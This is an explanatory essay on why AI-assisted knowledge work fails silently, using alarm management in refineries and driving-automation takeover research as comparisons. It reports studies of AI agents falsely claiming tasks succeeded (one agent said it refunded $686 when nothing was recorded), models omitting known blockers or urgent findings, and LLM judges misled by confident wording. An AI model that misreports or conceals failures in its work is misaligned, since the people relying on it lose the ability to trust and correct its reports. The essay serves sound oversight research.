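# Silent failure of AI assistance in knowledge work and the missing signal for human takeover

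## How alarms and human takeover work in process control

Process control is the use of instruments and computers to run refineries, chemical plants, paper mills and power stations, with a few people in a control room. The automation does nearly all the work nearly all the time. When it fails or meets conditions its designers did not foresee, a person has to stop relying on it and do the task, or the rest of it, by hand. This is called takeover, and psychologists have studied it in control rooms and on flight decks for more than forty years.

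Takeover needs people who can still do the work without the machine (their manual fallback), and it needs something that prompts them to start, a takeover trigger. In a control room the trigger is usually an alarm. A similar division of labour has now reached offices, hospitals and law firms, where AI systems draft briefs, suggest diagnoses and write programs while a person supervises. But a wrong brief usually looks like a right one, and nothing rings. This is a silent failure: a usable-looking result and no warning. A visible failure comes with a crash, a failed test or an alarm. (Engineers also use the term "fail-silent", confusingly, for a device that stops giving any output when it fails, which is close to the opposite.)

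### From the sensor to the operator

A refinery's fuel gas mix drum illustrates the loop. This vessel mixes by-product gases from different units before the refinery burns them as fuel. It should hold vapour, because any liquid that overflows runs into the pipes that feed the furnaces. A sensor measures the liquid level, and the control system compares each reading with a limit that engineers set in advance. When the level passes the limit, an alarm sounds and a colour-coded entry appears on the operator's screen. The operator then has to work out whether the instrument is wrong, some gas has condensed, or liquid is pouring in from another unit, and which unit that is. The response may be as small as asking a colleague outside to drain the drum or as large as shutting down part of the refinery.

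ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines an alarm narrowly. As the consultancy exida explains in *Alarm Management*, the operator must be able to see or hear the signal, and it must indicate something abnormal (a pump that stops in normal operation does not qualify) and require a timely response. Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, and that the limit should leave the operator enough time to carry it out before conditions get worse. So before an alarm sounds, people have already decided which quantity to measure, which values are abnormal, and how the operator should respond.

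The last step, stabilising the plant or shutting it down, depends on how fast the failure develops and how much a shutdown costs. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that the automatic system should perform the shutdown where this is simple and cheap. Nobody can shut down an aircraft in the air, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. If the process will tolerate several minutes of neglect, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. In somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have drilled on a simulator. A failure that runs its course in seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, is too fast for a person to handle and needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge thought engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

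### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge published her paper four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators had blamed the accident partly on operator error, and managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for operators to be removed, as Strauch recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). Bainbridge objected that automation does not really remove them. A designer who automates whatever can be automated still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, and with two new jobs, watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

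Vigilance experiments dating back to Mackworth's work in 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. People therefore cannot monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But somebody still has to notice when the alarm system stops working, and an operator who has seen the automation behave well for months will not be watching for that failure. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log of readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

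Part of the trouble seems to lie in watching as opposed to doing. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. If that holds generally, automation removes a means of detection along with the labour, since the person who used to do the job would have noticed some faults just by doing it. (Bainbridge was careful here: manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at for their own task, and may be as poor as anyone at noticing it in the others.)

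An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may now control like a novice, and will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Diagnosis suffers too, because people retrieve knowledge easily when they use it often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. An operator in manual control also keeps track of what the process is doing and is about to do. Operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture. Someone who takes over in a hurry doesn't have it, and must act when something is already wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

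Bainbridge saw that this could stay hidden for a generation, because former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, using skills that later operators would never acquire. Because the best automation gives people the least practice, it also requires the most training. Later evidence on whether using AI erodes skill in the same way is a separate matter.

Bainbridge's last point applies even to an attentive, practised operator. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them too quickly, and weighs too many factors, for anyone to follow in real time. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look broadly acceptable, and if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it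 is unclear what the operator should judge them by. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. The task is impossible partly because of time pressure, though. Bainbridge ended by remarking that people who work without such pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and a lawyer who has a free afternoon to review a draft brief is in a much better position than a reactor operator.

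### Faults that automation hides

Bainbridge remarks in the paper that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps a tank at a constant level by adjusting the inflow, and the tank begins to leak. As the leak grows, the controller opens the inlet valve further, so the level reading, which is the one number an operator would naturally look at, stays constant until the valve is fully open. By the time the level drops, the leak is already large. A slow fault like this is more dangerous than a sudden break, which is easy to spot, because the trend shows up only when it is beyond control. Bainbridge's remedy was to have the automatic system also watch for unusual movement, which in this example means an alarm on the valve as well as on the level.

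*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM* on the lessons of automation for AI, includes a comparable case from aviation. In 1985, one engine failed on China Airlines Flight 006, a 747. The crew relied on the autopilot while they dealt with the failure, which contributed to the pilot's disorientation. The aircraft then plunged 30,000 feet.

Bainbridge's second remark concerns graceful degradation, the engineering term for a gradual loss of performance instead of a sudden stop. She advised against it for computers, although lists comparing people with machines had counted it as a human strength. When a system gets worse in small steps, the person monitoring it has nothing definite to notice. "Automatic systems should fail obviously," she wrote. On this view, designers should prefer visible failures to silent ones, even if this reduces performance somewhat,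 because the operator can respond only to failures they can detect.

### An alarm flood at Toledo

Industrial alarms fall well short of this ideal. On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board reconstructed the day in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). Under industry guidance, one operator can handle at most about 10 alarms in 10 minutes. After a leak that morning upset the plant, alarms on the console for the affected units came at or above that rate from about 7 a.m. until the fire, except for two ten-minute periods. The console logged 3,712 alarms in roughly twelve hours.

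At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve that sent liquid naphtha, a light and flammable fraction of crude oil, into a tower that was running on vapour alone. While the tower was filling, an operator "shelved" its two high-level alarms, temporarily removing them from the active list. The naphtha overflowed through a bypass line into the refinery's fuel gas mix drum, and the drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. Nobody in the control room radioed the crew outside until 6:17, just after a second, more urgent level alarm. The console received 55 alarms in those seven minutes. The two brothers, trying to drain the drum as fast as they could, released naphtha onto the ground, and the vapour ignited at 6:46.

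The most frequent alarm in the last hour and a quarter was for high flow into the drum from the unit that contained the overflowing tower. It pointed almost directly at the cause, and at its peak it went off 22 times in a minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04. The investigators concluded that less overloaded operators could have found the source and prevented or limited the accident. This is a judgement about what might have happened, but the log makes it plausible.

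The usual performance measures would have given little warning of such a day. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, averaged over at least 30 days. That allows almost seven hours of flood in a month, all of which can fall on one operator's shift. CSB asked ISA to add targets for single floods, and CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that ISA intends to do so.

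Signals can also mislead without a flood of alarms. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal, not what the valve had done. The difference between a control room and an office is therefore one of degree, since control rooms bury true signals and sometimes display false ones. Still, a correct alarm sounded at Toledo because someone had decided years earlier what level of liquid was too high, and investigators could later tell to the minute when each warning came. Few people who review an AI-written document have a comparable alarm or record.

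### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

The same few quantities describe how good a warning is, whether it comes from an instrument, software or a reader who thinks something looks off. If an automated system produces 1,000 results and 50 are wrong, the base rate, the share of results that are wrong, is 5%. A checker that flags 40 of the 50 wrong results has a hit rate of 80%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 correct results, its false-alarm rate is 10%.

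| | Wrong results | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 |

Of the 135 flagged results, 40 are wrong, so the precision of the checker's warnings is about 30%. If the system improves until only 10 results in 1,000 are wrong, and the checker performs as before, it catches 8 of the 10 and raises 99 false alarms. Precision falls to about 7%, and someone who follows up every warning finds nothing wrong roughly 13 times out of 14. Few people would keep following them up with the same care. Better automation reduces the total number of errors, but it also makes each warning less credible.

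Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. In the first case, the checker is right about 895 of 1,000 results, while a colleague who approved everything without reading it would be right about 950 and catch no errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it. In the example, it would lower the hit rate, because a checker who defers to the system might flag 20 of the 50 wrong results instead of 40. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* reports that analyses of early autopilot accidents found pilots who accepted the autopilot's output blindly and pilots who failed to act because it had not alerted them. Relying on alerts is reasonable when the alarms are good, but when there are no alarms, it leads people to treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

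### The argument moves to generative AI

Users of generative AI systems, which produce text, program code or images on request, are in a position similar to the one Bainbridge described. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) compares her argument and the research that followed it with early studies of people using these tools at work. The main parallel is a shift from producing work to evaluating it. Programmers with a coding assistant spent long stretches reviewing its suggestions, and some compared the work to proofreading. When they had to find a bug in code they had not written, they had no sense of where it was likely to be. They lacked what human-factors researchers call situational awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

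Simkute and colleagues also describe a loss of the incidental feedback that is important for noticing faults. Automation in paper mills moved operators into control rooms, away from the sounds and smells that had helped them diagnose trouble. In some commercial aircraft, a system that automatically feathers the propeller of a failed engine deprived pilots of the cue that the engine had shut down. Programmers who get code from an assistant instead of a question-and-answer website don't see the arguments, rival solutions and complaints that would have surrounded it. The new studies also found complacency. Some programmers skimmed generated code instead of reading it, and advertising writers, including experts, were overconfident in AI drafts and revised them too little.

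The parallel has limits. Simkute and colleagues are mainly concerned with lost time and mental effort, and a reviewer who loses an hour to a bug has already noticed it. Their evidence comes from early tools. Current models make far fewer mistakes, though by Bainbridge's reasoning rarer failures make monitoring harder. The vigilance experiments also apply only partly, because they tested people watching displays where almost nothing happened. A reviewer has a full page to read and can stop, look things up and come back the next day, which a driver cannot do when an automated car fails without warning.

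The reviewer has no equivalent of the alarms that Bainbridge relied on to make up for human inattention. She had concluded that people could not keep watch themselves, and the skills she wanted operators to keep were mostly for use after an alarm had sounded. An alarm needs a variable that an instrument can measure and a limit that someone has set. A control system can measure the level in a drum, but there is usually no instrument for measuring the soundness of a legal argument or the correctness of a diagnosis. Plant operators also discover missed alarms sooner or later, because tanks overflow, while a wrong document can sit in a file for years. Even if a firm employs people who could do every task well by hand, that ability may not protect anyone if nothing tells them when to use it.

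## Why wrong AI output arrives without a warning

### The missing part of the alarm loop

Compared with the drum alarm at Toledo, AI-drafted work usually lacks the sensor reading, and often the limit as well.

| | Drum | Legal brief | Diagnosis | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What matters | Height of the liquid | Whether the argument holds | The patient's actual disease | Whether it does what the user needs |
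| Instrument | Level sensor | None (a database can confirm that a cited case exists) | Later tests, or the course of the illness | Compiler and automated tests |
| Limit | Set in advance by engineers | None | Seldom available when the doctor decides | Pass or fail, for each test that someone wrote |

Programs come closest to giving a warning when they are wrong. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and automated tests compare a program's results with answers someone wrote beforehand. But a payroll program that uses last year's tax rate still runs without an error, and the tests catch the mistake only if one of them uses this year's rate.

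The reading also has to be independent of the system it checks. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed only that the command to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The message "your refund has been processed" has the same weakness when it comes from the AI system that was supposed to issue the refund. It may appear even if the company's records show no refund.

A language model could in principle warn the user by declining to answer or by responding "I don't know." Such abstention would be a good trigger for human takeover, because it would show a person exactly which part of the work to do by hand. But models abstain less often than their error rates would justify, and researchers have a fairly detailed explanation for this.

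### Why language models guess

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In one example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The explanation has one part for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. It learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns. It can't work out a birthday that appears in the training text once or never, because birthdays don't follow patterns, but it still learns that a question about a birthday is usually followed by a date.

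Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that assigns probabilities to texts can do this sorting, if one counts every text above a certain probability as valid. Suppose half the statements to be sorted are true and half are random plausible errors. Then, for a model fresh from pretraining,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

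The division gives a tiny number for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, here the gap between how often the model produces high-probability texts and how often such texts occur in the training data. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if nothing in the data distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, the model can only sort them by guessing at random. Its sorting error is then near one half, and the bound on its writing error approaches 100%.

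Kalai and Vempala had already derived a limit of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in its training data was true.

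None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Developers could push a model in that direction in the second stage, post-training, where they adjust its behaviour. The paper blames test scoring for the fact that developers have not pushed further. Like many school exams, most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will score higher than one that abstains whenever it is unsure, and will look like the better product. Of the ten widely used tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

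"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 9. If a model is 70% sure of its answer, the expected score for giving it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points, so it should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5, so it should answer. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t.

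Kalai and colleagues prove their bound on pretraining for an idealised setting. Their explanation of post-training is an argument from incentives. They prove that a model built to maximise these scores would never abstain, and developers who compete on the scores plausibly end up with such models. But Kalai and colleagues do not train models with and without this scoring to measure how much it contributes.

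The proposal would also make only some silent failures visible. Models repeat errors from their training text, and can do so with high confidence. Even a model that follows the 90% rule perfectly will be wrong in one out of ten answers it gives at exactly 90% confidence, and nothing will mark those errors for the reader.

The errors have become rarer, though perhaps not steadily. InfoQ (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in OpenAI's internal evaluation, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported that developers who tried the next version, GPT-6.2, found hallucinations increasing again (*跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋*, 2026).

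### Fluency and truth

Readers often use the quality of writing as a rough guide to the quality of the work. This makes some sense with a human author, because someone who has not done the reading often struggles to write about it in confident detail. A cue like this is useful to the extent that it appears more often in correct work than in wrong work.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and that 90% of the correct drafts read smoothly but only 40% of the wrong ones do. Then 24% of the rough drafts are wrong, compared with about 2% of the smooth ones, and a reader who double-checks the rough drafts can find 30 of the 50 errors. Now suppose that 90% of the wrong drafts read smoothly too. Then 5% of both the smooth and the rough drafts are wrong, so the style no longer helps the reader decide which drafts to check.

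Language models are close to the second case, for the reason Kalai and colleagues give. The form of a sentence follows patterns that occur millions of times in the training text, while the particular fact in it may occur once, so a model can get the form right whether or not it has the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular systems for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two gave equally believable titles, with a university and a year. All three titles were wrong, and so were the years.

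### Agents that report success

An AI agent, a language model that can also take actions such as changing a booking, can make false statements about its own work as well as about the world. Reporting a task as done when the agent has not done it is called a false success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in two public collections of test runs.

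In the larger collection, agents built on eight models handled requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. After each conversation, a program checked whether the company's database matched the state the task required, an independent check that ordinary office work lacks. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message.

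| | Runs | Failures | Reported as success | Acknowledged | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In one airline case, the agent told the customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the database had no record of either. Roughly one in ten airline and retail conversations, counting successful runs, ended with a false report of success.

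False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in this reasoning the model tended to explain why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The second collection contains errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agents wrote code to do each errand and recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database at the end. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, 1,425 (76%) were recorded as "success". That figure leaves out runs that stopped without recording anything, and all runs by two types of agent that never recorded "fail". In a typical false success, the agent repeatedly looked up data, changed nothing, and then declared the task complete. The share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88% of failures, and fell to 70% on the hardest,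 so a supervisor who checks mainly the hard tasks would be checking where failures are least likely to be recorded as successes.

The telecom result is the most interesting one for finding a substitute for an alarm. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could act on the system. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could independently check the system's state, and only 15 of 442 failures ended in a false report of success. If an agent says the phone is working again and the customer can see that it isn't, the customer will soon say so. Advani presents this as an observation, not proof of a cause, which seems right because there was only one setting of this kind and it also differed from the others in other ways.

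The models in the study are no longer current, so the percentages can't be taken as rates for the agents that companies use now. The customer-service runs used models from the generation of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, and the app runs used models from the much older generation of GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and LLaMA-3.

### AI judges and simple classifiers

Companies that run thousands of agents often have another language model read the record of each run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five models as judges on the customer-service runs, with five kinds of instructions. Each judge was scored by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, including the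 actions the agent should have taken.

Confident wording appears to be the main reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when Advani deleted the agent's closing message from the record, but only 0.58 when the message was left in. Advani also compared three judges' ratings of false successes with their ratings of failures that the agent had acknowledged. The agent had failed in both groups, so a judge unaffected by wording would have rated them alike, but these judges rated the confidently worded runs as more likely to be complete, by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

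Simple statistical classifiers that only count words and pairs of words did better. Advani trained them to separate false successes from real ones. On tasks that were not in their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and they took about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with four seconds for an AI judge. A classifier that was not given the closing message did almost as well as one given only that message, which suggests that the classifiers did not merely relearn the phrases Advani had used to label the runs.

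This is consistent with the point about fluency. The text evidently does carry information about whether the task succeeded, but the classifiers learned to detect it from thousands of runs whose outcomes somebody had already checked against a database. They also worked less well outside the setting they were trained on. A classifier trained on airline runs and applied to retail runs, or the reverse, fell to about 0.69, and the simplest version needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting to recover most of the loss. A law firm that cannot tell which of its past AI-drafted briefs were wrong has nothing to train such a classifier on.

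Even where it works, such a classifier only helps people decide what to look at. Out of 1,000 customer-service runs with about 70 false successes, it could flag 100 runs, 50 of them correctly, and miss the other 20 false successes. That is a hit rate of 72% and a precision of 50%.

Advani compares this with a hit rate of 13% for the best judge when it also flags a tenth of the runs, but the comparison is unfair to the judge. The published hit rates and precisions imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's sample and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, flagging a tenth of the runs can catch at most about 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the base rate, and the classifier still does clearly better, with 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

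The study's most striking contrast, 0.95 for a classifier and at most 0.54 for the judges on the app tasks, should be set aside because that test contained no successful runs. The classifier had to separate false successes from failures that the agent had already recorded and that needed no detector. A judge that correctly rated every run as failed would have scored about 0.5.

### Reports that leave something out

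A false success contains at least one false sentence, which somebody could in principle check. A report can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that stops the work. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the main finding is that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work (Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If an agent cannot open the sales file for March and does not say so, an analyst who receives its finished report on twelve months of sales has no reason to suspect a problem.

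The wording of a request can also cause omissions. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that collapses a lung and presses on the heart). When Shin asked four models to report all clinically significant findings, they mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models still completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases.

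Three larger models were tested on 24 of the scenarios. GPT-5 omitted the urgent finding from every valid response to the nodule request, but many of its responses were empty, leaving only nine pairs for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always omitted it. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83% of cases, even when Shin had told it to report only the nodule, so the omission is not inevitable in language models.

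A model that reports only on the nodule when asked about it is arguably just following instructions. That defence seems fair for the strictest version of the request, which told the models to mention nothing else. It is weaker for the ordinary work-up, since a competent radiologist who saw a collapsed lung would be expected to mention it. Shin replies that instructions cause the same blindness in people. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. In another, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity because they were trying to determine whether the patient had melanoma.

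The scenarios were written descriptions assembled from templates, and two AI models scored the results, so the exact rates may not hold in a hospital. But a reviewer there would face the same difficulty. A doctor who checks each sentence of the nodule report against the scan will find them all correct, but can't tell from the report whether the rest of the scan was normal or the model skipped it. Someone has to read the scan again and look for anything the report left out.

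That was also the remedy that worked in Shin's test. A second model received the original description and the narrow report, and looked for critical findings the report had left out. It recovered the missing finding in all 24 scenarios that had one, and raised a false alert in 3 of the 24 scenarios that contained nothing urgent. The second model succeeded because it had the source material, which a manager who sees only the finished document lacks.

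### Work with no right answer

Even with the source material at hand, a reviewer may have no standard to judge the work by. Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, observe that there is seldom one right way to summarise a document, design a presentation or write a piece of code. A summary may contain no factual error and still emphasise the wrong things or put readers off with its tone. Sarkar and colleagues expect people to accept such work readily, because people tend to settle for good enough results and an AI draft without obvious mistakes looks good enough.

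They regard factual hallucinations as the smaller problem, "gaps we know how to plug". That was optimistic in 2024, given how strongly test scores still reward guessing, although the fall in error rates partly supports their view. Their main point becomes stronger as factual errors disappear, because a growing share of the remaining errors are ones that no database could catch.

It also affects what anyone can measure, because people can't calculate a hit rate unless they agree on which outputs are wrong. Two partners in a law firm can read the same AI summary of a contract and disagree about whether it gives enough space to the termination clause, and later events may never settle the disagreement. The firm can still decide what would make a summary bad enough to redo by hand, but it has to do so before the summaries arrive, much as the refinery's engineers had to choose a level for the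 drum.

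## How well people notice failures with and without a warning

People can notice a failure without a warning. For example, a lawyer may already know the case that an AI-drafted brief misdescribes, or a programmer may happen to enter the one value that breaks a program. To measure how often this happens and how much a warning would help, researchers have to stage failures and count how many people react. Much of this research is on automated driving, where failing to take over can lead to a crash within seconds. There are fewer experiments on office work and medicine, they are more recent, and most of them gave participants no warning.

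### Silent failures on the road

In a partially automated car, software steers and brakes while the driver supervises. When the software detects that it is reaching its limits, it can issue a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to take the wheel. It can't warn the driver about a problem it hasn't detected, for example when it is following the wrong road marking or has missed a truck.

Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, compared failures with and without an alert in a driving simulator, and also varied how critical the situation was. Drivers took over later without an alert, but on average the delay was too small to matter much in practice. The alert made more difference to how they drove after taking over. Unwarned drivers accelerated or braked more sharply and came closer to a collision, by margins that Alambeigi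 and McDonald considered significant for safety. The criticality of the situation mattered more than the alert, and the alert's effect varied with it. The worse driving after unwarned takeovers would fit Bainbridge's point that an operator needs to understand what is going on before acting, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

Other studies left out the alert to test what makes a silent failure easy or hard to notice. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), drivers supervised a simulated car on a tight bend. In every 15-second trial the automated steering developed a constant error, so that the car drifted towards the edge of the road, quickly in some trials and almost imperceptibly in others. Drivers pulled a paddle behind the steering wheel when they noticed, and did so before the end of 85.6% of the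 trials. This figure may understate how many failures they would have noticed, because in the mildest trials the car was still on the road when the trial ended, and the driver might have reacted a few seconds later.

Drivers reacted more slowly when the drift was milder, much as an operator would be slow to spot Bainbridge's leaking tank. In some trials, Mole and colleagues also had drivers listen for target letters and count them, and this mental load affected their reactions too. Reactions varied widely between drivers and from one trial to the next. Their model, which included this variation, predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures, since an average reaction time can look safe even when a sizeable minority of drivers react too late.

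*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and Romano, 2019; NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks) reports a similar result. All 30 drivers eventually noticed every silent failure, a hit rate of 100%. But when drivers also had a visual task, they took over later and strayed out of their lane more often, and some noticed the failure only after the car had left its lane.

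In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues tested whether a better display could make up for the missing alarm, using 48 drivers on a simulated city route. The car failed six times on each drive, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board or a parked car pulled out. Three of the four groups had a display projected onto their view of the road, which showed coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, the path it planned to take, or both. When the car failed, the hazard had no box around it, or the planned path ran straight through the hazard. The display therefore showed evidence of the failure, but no alarm sounded.

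Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures that Wang and colleagues counted, about 85%. (Six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288, so the count omits about a quarter.) The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues infer an indirect benefit, because drivers with a display reported better awareness of the situation, and drivers who reported better awareness took over more often. That inference is weak, because drivers reported their awareness in a questionnaire after each event. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been alert, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

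Even though the car failed repeatedly, drivers who saw its planned path trusted it more than drivers with no display, by about 16 points on a scale where the average rating was 46. Showing people a system's planned actions may reassure them more than it helps them catch its mistakes.

No group in this study had an alarm, so the study cannot show what difference an alarm would have made. All the drivers had also experienced a failure during practice, so they knew the car could miss things.

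These experiments give too optimistic a picture of office work. The car gave no warning, but drivers could still see the failure on the road. A driver can see the lane marking slide under the bonnet, has a constantly updated view of the outcome, and knows from years of driving what it should look like. Someone who reviews a contract summary has no continuous view of the outcome. When Wang and colleagues initially hid the hazard from view, drivers took over much less often, and those who did took over about a second later, when the average margin was only 1.1 seconds.

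### Programmers and hidden defects

The closest test in knowledge work is in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted work without examining it. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

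In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent about it. They could submit the code only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

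Participants did not know that Dissanayake and colleagues had decided what the agent would produce. The six tasks resembled parts of a gym's booking system. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a defect that the checks did not catch but that one particular kind of input would expose.

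| Task | Hidden defect | Input that exposes it | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | Readings that arrive out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
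| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest one | An early request that appears late in the list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats capitals and small letters as different | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across the six defects, so a different set of defects could have produced quite a different total. The 39% is therefore not a general success rate for programmers.

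The programmers' confidence was nearly useless for telling whether they had fixed the defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average rating was only slightly higher when they had fixed it.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the code was somewhat more informative. The 16 who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But ratings were not comparable between people, so they were informative only relative to each person's usual level.

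#### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one thing beyond the required checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its work, so they were not simply lazy. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each attempt step by step and identified where the 43 misses happened.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
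| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a real requirement, but not the one the code violated | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
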